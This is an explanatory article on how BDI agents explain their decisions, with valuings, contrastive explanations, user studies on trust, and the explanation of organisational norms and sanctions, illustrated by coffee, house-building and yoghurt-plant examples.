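The notes in square brackets are new. They record each option's quality, cost and distance, and the agent uses them to rank the options.

Such a ranking gives the agent what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls valuings, which are reasons that directly express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as someone's liking for snow. A valuing is narrower than a value like security, which applies to many situations. In the program, a valuing is a preference for one option over another. Winikoff and colleagues took this way of representing preferences from *No Pizza for You*, a paper by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues on getting agents to explain their decisions in terms of moral values. A program can treat coffee quality in the same way, though it is not really a moral value.

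### Deriving an explanation

The explanation function takes a question, the tree and the trace, which is the sequence of actions the agent performed. It returns a set of explanatory factors, each of them a single reason. Suppose a staff card is available, Jo has money, and Ann is out. Jo walks to the shop, and someone asks why. The rules give five factors:

1. The condition of the chosen option held: Jo had money.
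2. The condition of another option failed: Ann was not in her office.
3. A further option was available but Jo did not take it, so there is a valuing: he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.
4. A later action needs the result of this one: Jo had to be at the shop to get coffee there. Winikoff and colleagues call this kind of factor a link.
5. The action served a goal: Jo wanted to get coffee from the shop. The function leaves out the goal of getting coffee, because it is less specific.

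If the action had a precondition, the function would normally include that too. If Ann had been in her office, the second factor would disappear and the third would cover both options Jo passed over.

Another algorithm turns the factors into English and can use the notes in the tree to explain the preference itself. If quality matters most, it reports that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If the other attributes can outweigh quality, it can report that Jo chose the kitchen despite its poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

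The function also handles failed attempts. Suppose Jo sets off for Ann's office, but Ann leaves for a meeting before he arrives, so he goes to the shop instead. The explanation then includes his failed attempt to get pod coffee.

### Do people want to hear the preference?

Winikoff and colleagues first tested the idea in a survey of 109 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read about the coffee scenario, learned which source the agent had chosen, and ranked five explanations. For pod coffee, the explanations were roughly:

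| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| General valuing and belief | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money |
| General valuing | This is the best coffee available |
| Specific valuing | This is better than the kitchen's coffee and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in her room |
| Goal and enabling belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room |

People ranked the first and third explanations above the others, including the last, which follows the pattern that Harbers and colleagues recommend as a default. In two of the three groups, people also preferred the valuing with a belief to the specific valuing alone. The general valuing by itself came last, except among people whose agent had gone to the shop, which had the best coffee.

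The second survey used a different choice. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked 74 people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. SAM's user normally walks or cycles home, but today SAM has bought a bus ticket without asking. The full explanation had four kinds of factor:

- beliefs: no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus
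- a valuing: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user
- a link: the user needed a ticket in order to take the bus
- a desire: SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus

Participants ranked five combinations of these factors. They ranked the valuing with the beliefs highest. The full explanation and the valuing alone came next, with no significant difference between them. Beliefs alone and beliefs with the desire came last.

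In Winikoff and Sidorenko's analysis, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by 11. Including beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while including a link cut them by about two thirds. The figure for valuings may be too high. When they separately analysed the five whole explanations, the odds of preferring the valuing with beliefs were about 4.7 times the odds of preferring beliefs alone, and these two explanations differ only in the valuing. Valuings had the largest effect by either estimate.

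The low score for links is less informative, because the only explanation with a link was also the longest. People may have disliked its length.

Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-factor explanations, which some earlier researchers had used, are too short. The survey partly supports this, since people preferred the valuing with beliefs to either alone. But they also preferred the valuing alone to the beliefs with the desire, so the kind of reason seems to matter more than the number.

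SAM's valuing reveals an assumption about the user, so the user can see what to correct if it is wrong. The survey did not measure this practical advantage. Someone who walks home for the exercise would see the mistake in the valuing, whereas "no bicycle was available" would not help them.

### Why this and not that?

The full list of factors can be long, and people who ask "why?" often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the method to questions of the form "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil. The answer still explains X, but it leaves out factors unrelated to the difference between X and F.

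In his example, the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could also have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. This agent evidently prefers the kitchen to the shop. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors. If the question adds "instead of a colleague's", only two remain:

| Factor in the full explanation | With the contrast |
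|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Removed: either card serves this goal |
| A staff card was available | Removed: this is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed: this concerns the earlier choice of coffee |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | Removed: this also concerns the earlier choice |
| It had its own card | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept |

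The method finds the lowest point in the tree where the agent chose between a branch leading to X and a branch leading to F. It removes from the explanation the goals and conditions that X and F share, along with the reasons for any choice made higher up. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that someone who asks about X doesn't object to what the agent did before X.

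How much this shortens the explanation depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. The two branches separate at the top of the tree, and under Winikoff's definition all six factors remain. Ann's absence is among them, though it has nothing to do with the shop, because the definition keeps the reasons for rejecting every alternative at the relevant choice, not just the foil.

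If the question doesn't name a foil, the method finds all possible foils and returns every factor relevant to at least one of them. For the staff card, these foils include going to the shop, so the answer again has six factors. The contrast shortens this explanation only if the person names a suitable alternative.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, a size based on the goal tree from the pancake study. For every action and every possible foil, he compared the number of factors in the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed about the same however long the full one became. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one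 for a logistics application. These results apply only when the foil is named, and they measure length in factors rather than in the words a person would have to read.

### Shorter explanations and trust

To find out whether people benefit, Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 responses. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third none. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation gives two goals and the fact that the robot has no mixer, while the contrastive one gives only that fact.

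The group with contrastive explanations reported significantly more trust in both systems than the group with full ones. The median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(Another passage in the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round.)

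The group without explanations did not differ significantly in trust from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce trust.

The other benefits of contrast were inconsistent. People who received contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, and that result could easily be chance, since understanding was tested six times and the p-value was 0.041. They were more confident in the system's behaviour in two scenarios. The groups did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

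At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The foils help explain these differences. In one scenario where people preferred the full version, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. That is enough for someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready, a reason the filter had removed.

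The drone scenario, which had the same result, has a similar problem. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station. Its contrastive explanation is that it could not charge yet because it was not at the station, and only the full version includes the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

An apparent mistake in the wording may also have affected the trust ratings. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation refers to guiding the rescuer. The contrastive versions don't contain this mistake. Some people may therefore have trusted the drone less because its full explanation didn't fit the situation, rather than because it was long.

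More trust is also not always better. An explanation that increased the owner's trust in a beer robot that miscounts would be harmful. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so higher ratings were appropriate there, but the study did not test whether contrastive explanations help people notice a faulty system.

### The same step at different times

A goal-plan tree does not represent time. Each condition in the tree either held or did not, but a BDI program may run the same plan many times with different beliefs. A plan can also be recursive, meaning that one of its steps is the goal it was written to achieve, and the tree for such a plan would be infinite. In AgentSpeaX, the system for Jason mentioned earlier, Winikoff and colleagues therefore derive explanations from the plans the agent ran, and attach a time to every factor.

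Their cleaning robot shows the problem. Its goal is to check a series of locations, and it has two plans for this. If there is no garbage where it stands, it moves to the next location and adopts the goal of checking again. If there is garbage, it picks it up and takes it to a bin. Part of a run looks like this:

| Time | Condition that held | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No garbage here | Moved to the next location |
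| 2 | Garbage here | Picked it up |

Someone asks why the robot picked up the garbage. The second check happened as a step of the plan that began at time 1, so the conditions of both plans belong in the explanation. Without times, the explanation would be that there was garbage here and there was no garbage here. With times, the contradiction disappears, because the robot found no garbage at time 1, moved on, and found some at time 2. (Winikoff's contrastive factors also have a place for a time, but he leaves it out of the definitions.)

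The question must also specify a time. With the second planted fault, the beer robot orders beer repeatedly, so "Why did you order beer?" could refer to any of the orders. Only those after the first delivery are faulty. AgentSpeaX cannot yet fully explain these faulty orders because it only partly supports plans that respond to new beliefs, such as the delivery plan.

AgentSpeaX also defines two messages, one for asking another agent for an explanation and one for the reply. The question specifies the action, the time and optionally a foil, and the asking agent suspends the intention concerned until the answer arrives. The beer robot's owner is also a Jason agent, so in principle it could question the robot while both are running, which the dashboard does not allow.

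### When both options were possible

Yan and colleagues define links between events that would explain Jo's trip to the shop by his intention to get shop coffee, and that intention by his goal of getting coffee. If he had gone to the kitchen instead, the chain would have ended at the same goal, so it does not explain why he chose the shop over the kitchen.

Comparing the conditions of two plans is sometimes enough to explain why an agent did one thing instead of another. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari explain why a version of the beer robot orders beer instead of taking one from the fridge. Their program finds the plan that would have produced the foil, identifies a condition that this plan needed, and searches the log for the event that made it false. In this case, the robot had stopped believing there was beer in the fridge. The method works here because the foil was impossible. They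 acknowledge that if both plans had been applicable, the method could not always explain why the agent preferred one, unless the platform recorded the reason.

A valuing supplies that reason if the agent chose by preference. Under Winikoff's rules, if an option was available and the agent did not take it, the agent must have valued it less. This inference is correct for an agent that ranks its options by quality, cost and distance, but not for one that picks at random. By default, Jason takes the first applicable plan in the program, so "I preferred this plan" would often mean only that the programmer had written it higher up in the file. For Jason agents, AgentSpeaX therefore includes a valuing only if the program contains separate information about preferences, which the ordinary beer robot lacks.

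A programmer could give the robot a choice between serving and refusing, with notes on how well each option satisfies the owner and respects the daily limit, and have it rank the limit higher. The robot could then explain a refusal by that ranking, which the existing robot can't do. But this would also change the robot's behaviour. The limit would no longer rule out the twelfth beer, and the robot could serve it if some other attribute outweighed the limit.

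## Building a house: explaining norms held by an organisation

The beer robot's daily limit was part of its own program, so a log of that one agent could contain every step that led to the refusal. An agent that works alongside others may act for a reason stored elsewhere, such as a rule of the organisation it has joined. *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, argues that explaining the members of such a group one at a time cannot explain how the group behaves. In their example, an organisation's productivity falls after some operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure. Each of them had a reason for what they did, but nobody intended the fall, so their individual reasons don't explain it.

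In another 2026 paper, Yan and colleagues extend the three-level framework from one agent to a multi-agent system, in which several agents act in a shared environment. Their example is building a house. They found no earlier work on agents that directly explains organisations, and their paper discusses possibilities without implementing them.

### Giacomo and the companies

Giacomo wants a house built within a budget and a time limit. He first holds an auction for each task to hire companies, then coordinates their work. In *Practical Session Programming Multiagent Systems* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2013), the companies must prepare the site, lay the floors and build the walls, in that order, before they can add the roof, windows and doors. The example comes with JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason agents with a programmable environment and organisation.

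One Jason agent acts for Giacomo and others act for companies A to E. Their beliefs, goals and plans make up the agent dimension of the system. The auctions belong to the environment dimension, which consists of artefacts, the tools and resources that the agents share. *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues) distinguishes agents from artefacts by their autonomy. An agent decides for itself whether to do what another agent asks, whereas an artefact just runs the operations that agents perform on it. According to a course page from Mines Saint-Étienne, an auction artefact displays the task, the maximum price, the current bid and the current winner, and has a single operation, `bid`.

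For the building work, Giacomo's agent sets up an organisation with a group and a scheme. The group contains roles such as bricklayer and plumber. The scheme divides the construction into ordered goals and bundles these into missions, and norms determine which role must commit to which mission. The group, scheme and norms make up the organisation dimension. The interaction dimension covers the connections between the other three dimensions, such as a company's bid in an auction or a signal notifying a company of a new obligation.

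Yan and colleagues plan to log every agent and artefact, much as they logged the beer robot. JaCaMo implements the organisation as a set of artefacts, so these logs would cover all four dimensions. When they wrote the paper, they were still implementing the framework and had not finished the domain level. Their questions and answers are therefore samples of what the tool should produce.

### How the floors become company E's obligation

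Suppose company E makes the lowest bid for laying the floors. In the original program, Giacomo's agent sends it a message with the contract, and company E adopts the role of bricklayer. A norm then requires it, as a bricklayer, to commit to the mission of laying the floors.

Committing to a mission does not yet oblige the company to start work. For that, the organisation uses a general norm, which Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, write roughly as follows (with longer variable names and added comments):

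```
norm ngoal: committed(Agent,Mission,Scheme)  // the agent has the mission
          & goal(Mission,Goal,_,Time)        // the mission includes the goal
          & well_formed(Scheme)              // the missions are properly staffed
          & ready(Scheme,Goal)               // the goals before it are achieved
   -> obligation(Agent, ngoal, achieved(Scheme,Goal,Agent), `now`+Time).
```

A scheme is well formed if each mission has a permitted number of agents committed to it or is already complete. When all four conditions hold, company E's obligation to lay the floors becomes active. It can then end in three ways:

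- It is fulfilled if company E achieves the goal before the deadline.
- It is unfulfilled if the deadline passes first.
- It is inactive if the conditions that created it no longer hold. Under this norm, that would happen if company E gave up the mission, although it might then violate the norm that required the commitment.

An artefact called the NormativeBoard tracks these states and sends a signal whenever one changes. In the sample signal for company E, the deadline is 20 minutes because the house is only simulated, whereas in the tutorial by Boissier and colleagues it is four days.

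### Five days late

Yan and colleagues also describe a case in which company E lays the floors too late. They ask why company E achieved the goal `floors_laid` and yet the NormativeBoard sent this signal (`bhsch` is the house-building scheme):

```
unfulfilled(obligation(companyE, done(bhsch, floors_laid)))
```

Their answer is that the deadline condition, "2026-02-20", was true and that company E carried out the goal on "2026-02-25".

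They give this case only in the developer's terms. The designer's and Giacomo's versions in the table are illustrations, written for comparison in the vocabulary proposed for those levels.

| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Developer | The NormativeBoard sent the `unfulfilled` signal because the deadline condition `2026-02-20` was true, and `companyE` executed `floors_laid` on `2026-02-25`. |
| Designer | The norm requiring company E, as bricklayer, to achieve the goal "floors laid" became unfulfilled because its deadline passed before company E achieved the goal. Company E achieved it five days later. |
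| Giacomo | Company E had to finish the floors by 20 February. It finished them on 25 February, five days late. |

The developer's answer combines two explanations, one of why the NormativeBoard sent the signal and one of how the obligation can be unfulfilled when the floors are there. According to the moise-lang project's documentation of the norm language, an obligation becomes permanently unfulfilled as soon as its deadline condition is true. The NormativeBoard should therefore have sent the signal on 20 February, because the deadline arrived while the floors were unfinished. Work done five days later cannot explain the signal, but it does explain why the floors are there although the obligation is unfulfilled. A person can easily understand the combined answer, but a program could not produce it by applying an explanation function to the signal, because such a function returns only events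 that came before the signal.

The designer's version would also be hard to generate. The proposed template for an unfulfilled norm has slots for the norm and the agent but not for the deadline, and the norm in the paper's example of an activated norm consists only of its type, the role and the goal.

Giacomo's version attributes the delay to company E, and the norm supports this. The time allowed for a goal starts when the goal becomes ready, so if another company had prepared the site late, company E's deadline would have moved too. If the time allowed is four days, as in the tutorial, an obligation due on 20 February would have become active on 16 February. The same rule moves the deadline for the walls, which nobody can start until the floors are finished. Giacomo could therefore get his house late even if every later company met its own deadline.

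None of the versions explains why company E took so long. In the sample answer for end-users, someone who asks why the house was delayed learns only that laying the floors "took longer than expected". If the reason was recorded at all, it is probably in company E's own log, perhaps as a failed plan. But an outside firm may have written company E's agent, in which case Giacomo may not have access to its log.

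Boissier and colleagues note that the company agents in the standard program never violate norms, so running it is unlikely to produce this case. They leave it to students to write a company agent that neglects its tasks, and to make Giacomo respond by holding a new auction that excludes this agent.

### Winning an auction counts as taking a role

Company E's obligation depends on the result of an auction, which is a fact about the environment, and on a role, which exists only in the organisation. A "counts as" rule can connect the two. *Programming Institutional Facts in Multi-Agent Systems* (De Brito, Hübner and Bordini, 2013) takes the idea from the philosopher John Searle, whose rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a ceremony counts as a marriage if a priest performs it correctly.

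Such rules are also called constitutive rules. They don't require anyone to do anything, but norms often depend on them. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) gives the example of a norm that obliges the winner of an auction to pay. The norm does not specify what makes someone the winner or what kind of transfer counts as a payment, so constitutive rules must define both.

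De Brito and colleagues (2013) rebuilt the house example with these rules. When an auction closes, being the current winner counts as playing the corresponding role. Giacomo's agent performs 19 actions instead of 46, partly because it no longer has to ask the winners to adopt their roles. The companies also lose the option, which they had in the original program, of ignoring Giacomo's message and never taking the role.

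Under another of their rules, preparing the site counts as achieving the organisation's goal "site prepared". The original program relies on the company to report that it has finished. If the company prepares the site but doesn't report it, the rest of the project waits even though the site is ready. An explanation that work on the floors cannot start because the site is unprepared would then match the organisation's records but be wrong about the site.

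Yan and colleagues use a "counts as" rule in a sample explanation that draws on several dimensions. The sample explains why company E bid and then played the role of bricklayer. The auction artefact created the fact that company E was the winner, and this fact counts as playing the role. A narrative limited to one dimension would leave out either the role, which belongs to the organisation, or the auction, which belongs to the environment.

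Another of their samples, however, describes the original way of hiring, in which Giacomo's agent sends company E the contract after perceiving that company E has won. The two samples seem to describe different programs. Company E accepts the role in one and receives it automatically in the other, so someone would need to know which program was running to tell whether company E agreed to do the job.

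Explanations that stay within one dimension can also stop too early. One sample explains that company E laid the floors because it had the goal of laying them, which is true but leaves out that the goal came from an obligation. Another explains the obligation by company E's bid. But a losing company also bids, and it receives no obligation. A fuller account of the original program would run through all four dimensions:

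1. Company E bids for the floors (interaction).
2. The auction artefact records it as the current winner (environment).
3. Giacomo's agent sends it the contract (interaction).
4. Company E adopts the role of bricklayer and commits to the mission (organisation).
5. Another company finishes the site, and company E's obligation becomes active (organisation).
6. A signal informs company E of the obligation (interaction).
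7. Company E adopts the goal and lays the floors (agent).

The proposed mapping functions would already join some of these dimensions. For example, when an auction artefact updates its current winner property, Giacomo's agent may receive this as a percept and then update a belief. The functions would combine these three logged events into a single event for the designer, in which the agent perceives the property.

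### What explains the activation of a norm

The explanation function that Yan and colleagues propose for the organisation would not produce this account. It explains each event by the first event in the life of whatever the event belongs to. The creation of a group explains what happens in the group, and the creation of a scheme explains what happens to its goals and norms. In the notation used for the beer robot, the rule for norms is:

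ρ¹(Norm Activated) = {Scheme Created}

So the floors norm became active for company E because the organisation created the house-building scheme.

Yet one of their sample questions is why the organisation did not activate the floors norm for the bricklayer, and the answer is that the goal "site prepared" had not yet been achieved. The function cannot return this answer, because for any event concerning a norm it returns only the creation of the scheme. There is also no event to ask about, just as there was none when the robot did not bring the beer.

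The sample answer also shows that the function doesn't explain why the norm becomes active. The scheme already exists while the site is unprepared and the norm is inactive, so the scheme's creation can't account for the later change. It would equally "explain" why the norm was later fulfilled, or why it was not. Boissier and colleagues ask students to change the organisation so that companies can prepare the site and lay the floors at the same time. Company E's obligation could then start earlier, but the function would return the same explanation as before.

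The general norm given by Hübner and colleagues suggests a better function, which nobody has proposed in these papers. It would return the events that made the norm's conditions true:

ρ¹(Norm Activated for company E) = {Mission Committed by company E, Goal Achieved "site prepared"}

If another company made the scheme well formed by being the last to commit to its mission, the function should return that commitment too. The proposed design level already records commitments and achieved goals, so this would need no new kinds of event.

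A program could answer the "why not" question by checking the norm's four conditions and reporting any that fail. If every mission needs at least one company, the scheme is not well formed until an electrician has committed to installing the electrical system. Until then, the floors norm would stay inactive even if the site were ready, and the correct, though perhaps surprising, explanation would be "because there is no electrician".

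Yan and colleagues present their function as one of several possibilities, and sketch two at the implementation level. The first explains an operation on an artefact by the previous operation on the same artefact, so company A's earlier bid might explain company E's bid. This would be right if company E was trying to undercut company A, but the function would return the same answer if company E always bid a fixed price. The second traces the bid from the agent's decision to act, through the action, to the operation in the auction artefact. This is closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but it requires matching log entries that may come from different machines, which they acknowledge is a challenge.

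### Explaining the rules themselves

So far, every explanation has taken the norm for granted. Someone might also ask why the organisation has this norm at all. In their *Perspectives* paper, Yan and colleagues separate an organisation's requirements, its specification and its current state, and each of these can concern its purpose, structure, functioning or regulation. Regulation includes norms, sanctions and "counts as" rules. Applied to the floors norm, this gives three different things to explain:

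| What needs explaining | Example from the house |
|---|---|
| State | The norm is active for company E. |
| Specification | Bricklayers must commit to laying the floors, and the goal has a limit of four days. |
| Requirement | Giacomo wants his house within a time limit. |

A log can show how the norm became active, but not why the limit is four days, which only Giacomo or the designer may know. A reason they give afterwards might be a justification, which shows that a decision is good but, as Yan and colleagues point out, may not describe how anyone reached it.

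Whether agents can explain their organisation's rules depends on where those rules are stored. No ant represents its colony's organisation, so an observer has to infer it from the ants' behaviour. If a designer builds the rules into the agents' code, the agents follow them but cannot cite them. In JaCaMo, the agents have access to the organisation's specification, so company E could in principle cite the norm that made it lay the floors. Yan and colleagues argue that this arrangement allows the widest range of explanations, but they expect each agent's account to reflect its position. An operator may know only its own tasks, a manager may know the overall plan, and an agent that regulates others could explain why it enforces a norm or applied a sanction.

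They also consider who would ask for an explanation. Public regulators may want to check that an organisation complies with the law, and an outside agent may want to understand an organisation before joining it. In the house-building tutorial by Boissier and colleagues, for example, the norms require a bricklayer to commit to building the walls as well as laying the floors. A company interested only in the floors would want to know this before accepting the role. If winning the auction counts as accepting the role, the company would need the explanation before bidding, when there is no log of the building work from which to generate it.

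## A yoghurt plant: how an agent represents norms and decides on sanctions

The house-building organisation kept its norms in an artefact, which also recorded that company E had missed its deadline. In the standard program, no agent judged the delay or decided what to do about it. Agents that hold the norms themselves have to notice violations, judge them and respond, so there are more decisions for someone to ask about.

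In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind to control myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yoghurt. They implemented the control program in JaCaMo but had not yet tried it on the physical plant. They left explanations of the agents' decisions for later work.

### A valve that misjudges the flow

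The program has four types of agent. A bottle agent takes an order for a type and amount of liquid and sends it to the plant agent, which assigns it to an available filling station. A unit agent runs the station. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow and opens the valve accordingly.

The estimate is hard to get right, because liquids flow differently and residue can clog the valve. In slides from July 2024, Yan and colleagues describe the clogging as random and hard to measure, and say that a hard-coded solution requires a lot of manual intervention. Their alternative is for the agents to monitor and correct each other, using five sanctions:

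| | Who sanctions whom | Sanction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | unit agent, valve agent | Adjust the estimated flow rate | The valve agent's image is below a threshold |
| S2 | unit agent, valve agent | Start the self-cleaning procedure | Three violations in a row |
| S3 | plant agent, unit agent | Adjust the unit agent's image | The unit agent's image is below a threshold |
| S4 | plant agent, unit agent | Stop considering the unit agent for orders | Five violations in a row |
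| S5 | plant agent, unit agent | Call a person to repair the station | Five violations in a row |

An agent's image is another agent's assessment of it, based on direct experience. (Reputation, by contrast, is an assessment that many agents share.)

Yan and colleagues describe all five sanctions as punishments, although S1 and S2 look more like maintenance. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues offer a better vocabulary in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016), which classifies sanctions along six dimensions, including purpose. Besides punishing its target, a sanction can guide it by telling it how to comply, which is roughly what S1 does.

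Another dimension is whether the target can easily notice the sanction. The plant agent carries out S3 and S4 by changing its own records about the unit agent, and the paper describes no step that informs the unit agent. The unit agent just stops receiving orders, and the plant agent would have to explain why.

S4 and S5 have the same condition, and the list does not show how the plant agent chooses between them. If both apply, the plant agent calls someone to repair a station that, according to the paper, it has permanently stopped using.

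### Norms and sanctions as separate rules

The plant's norms are written in NPL(s), an extension of the norm language that the house-building organisation used. As before, a norm has a condition and creates an obligation with four parts: who must act, a condition for the obligation to stay in force, what the agent must bring about, and a deadline. The deadline can be an event instead of a time, as in a moise-lang example where someone must do something before a room is full.

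The original language had no separate construct for a sanction, so a programmer had to express it as another obligation, such as a duty on someone to collect a fine. In another language, N-2APL, the sanction is part of the norm. NPL(s) gives it a rule of its own:

```
norm id : condition -> obligation(who, while, what, deadline)
   if unfulfilled: rule1(...), rule2(...).

sanction-rule rule1(...) : condition -> sanction(target, content).
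```

The norm lists the sanction rules to check when the obligation ends unfulfilled. It can also list rules for when the obligation is fulfilled, which makes rewards possible. Each rule has its own condition, so a violation does not automatically lead to a sanction. One norm can refer to several rules, and several norms can share a rule.

Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal and misses the deadline. A sanction rule then creates a fine of 20 for her, unless there is a record of her being in an emergency. The fine triggers another norm, which gives Bob two seconds to collect it multiplied by 10, so he must collect 200. If he doesn't, a further rule creates a sanction to remove him from the system.

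The interpreter only adds these sanctions to the store of facts. Alice pays nothing until Bob or something else acts on them, so "Alice was sanctioned" could mean either that the fine has been recorded or that Bob has collected it. The emergency condition, like the earlier test for Monday, depends only on the stored facts.

### One norm and one sanction rule from the plant

The unit agent's program contains two norms and two sanction rules. The following norm and rule lead to the self-cleaning procedure (with longer variable names and added comments):

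```
norm n2: level(Valve,Bottle,Level) & .my_name(Unit)  // the fill level is known
   -> obligation(Unit, n2, update_factors(Valve,Bottle,Level),
        deviation_factor(Valve,Bottle,"negative",_) &  // the fill was wrong
        learning_factor(Valve,Bottle,Image,_,_,_) &
        threshold(Min,_) & Image < Min)                // the valve's image is low
   if unfulfilled: s1(Valve,Bottle), s2(Valve,Bottle).
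```

sanction-rule s2(Valve,Bottle):
        learning_factor(Valve,Bottle,_,_,_,Count) &
        threshold(_,Max) & Count >= Max                // too many violations in a row
   -> sanction(Valve, self_cleaning(Bottle)).
```

When an agent learns how full a bottle is, the norm requires it to update its records on the valve agent that filled the bottle. If the records show that the fill was wrong and that the valve agent's image is too low, this obligation counts as unfulfilled, and the agent must check the two sanction rules.

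One sanction rule creates a sanction requiring the valve agent to clean the valve if it has committed at least the maximum number of violations in a row. The other rule, `s1`, applies to lower counts and requires the agent to adjust its estimate. The two conditions exclude each other, so exactly one sanction applies.

This norm is a strange choice for these sanctions. It obliges the unit agent to keep records, and the unit agent's obligation ends unfulfilled, yet the valve agent receives the sanction. A program that put the code directly into words would produce the explanation that the valve agent had to clean the valve because the unit agent had not updated its records. That is false, since the sanction depends on those records.

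A badly filled bottle violates the other norm, `n1`. This norm obliges the unit agent to fill the bottle to a level within a given range, and it becomes unfulfilled if the level is outside that range. NPL(s) can link a violation directly to its sanction, but the case study gives `n1` no sanction rules.

The code also differs from the list of sanctions, which requires cleaning after three violations in a row. In the code, the valve agent's image must be low as well, so an agent with a good record could spoil three bottles in a row without having to clean the valve. The slides by Yan and colleagues contain a version of `n2` without the image test, in which any wrong fill leaves the obligation unfulfilled. To explain why a valve agent escaped a sanction, one would need to know which version was running.

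### From a bad bottle to a sanction

The steps between violation and sanction follow the general process that Nardin and colleagues proposed. This process keeps norms and sanction rules in a store called De Jure, and the history of sanctions and their results in another called De Facto. Five capabilities use these stores: a Detector, an Evaluator, an Executor, a Controller and a Legislator. In the plant, the unit and plant agents have the Detector, Evaluator and Executor, and the valve agent has only the Executor.

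Suppose an order asks for 190 to 210 millilitres of milk and the bottle ends up with 180. (These numbers are invented.)

1. The Detector, which in practice is the NPL(s) interpreter inside the unit agent, compares the level with the norm and finds a violation.
2. The Evaluator updates two sets of records. The deviation factor covers this bottle: whether the fill was wrong, and by how much. The learning factor covers the valve agent's history: its image, how often it has violated the norm, and how well earlier sanctions worked.
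3. The interpreter checks the sanction rules. If the valve agent's image is low and this is its second violation in a row, it adds the sanction `adjust_flow_rate` to the unit agent's beliefs.
4. The new belief triggers a Jason plan, which acts as the Executor. The plan sends the valve agent a signal to update its estimate.
5. The valve agent's own Executor responds to the signal.

Jason plans perform all of these capabilities except detection, so programmers can give different agents different ways of handling a sanction. This is what makes the architecture flexible. The case study uses little of that flexibility, as a comparison with the general process shows:

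| Step | Choice the general process allows | What happens in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a violation | None, though the agent may lack information | The interpreter compares the level with the norm |
| Decide whether to sanction | The agent may excuse the violation | A threshold for the image settles it |
| Choose the sanction | Any sanction linked to the norm | The number of violations in a row settles it |
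| Carry it out | The agent may refuse | The agent always obeys |
| Review whether it worked (Controller) | The agent judges the result | Left out |
| Change the norms or sanctions (Legislator) | The agent may add, remove or revise them | Left out |

Nardin and colleagues give an example of a freer choice, in which three neighbours sell solar power together. Mary's panel breaks down because she did not follow the manufacturer's service recommendations, so the group receives a lower price. The other two could ignore the violation, advise her to have the panel serviced, trust her less, ask for compensation or warn other people about her. John has had good experiences with Mary and excuses her. Joseph has no experience with her, so he goes by the sanctions that others usually apply. Both know of the same violation and the same norm, but they decide differently because their histories with her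 differ.

The unit agent also uses the valve agent's history, but its designers decided in advance what each history would lead to, so two unit agents with the same rules and records would always reach the same decision. The count of violations explains why the unit agent ordered cleaning, but the designers would have to say why it takes three violations rather than four.

The rules also don't depend on how well earlier sanctions worked, although the learning factor is supposed to include this. If cleaning doesn't help, the unit agent will order it again after the next bad bottle.

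The Executor is the easiest place to add a real choice. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could decide whether to enforce a sanction, and a programmer would need only ordinary plans for this. For example, the unit agent could have two plans for the same sanction, one that orders cleaning immediately and another that waits until the current order is complete. Its log could then record which plan it selected and under which condition.

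### Norms that constrain the agent's own plans

The valve agent fills a bottle badly because its estimate is wrong, not because it decides to violate a norm. Most research on norms in BDI agents deals with whether an agent should itself comply with a norm, a decision this example doesn't include.

*Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues) extends a BDI interpreter so that norms affect which plan the agent selects. In its example, an agent responding to an emergency in a high-risk area has a plan to isolate the area, evacuate people to another area and reroute traffic. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the new traffic route to be nearby.

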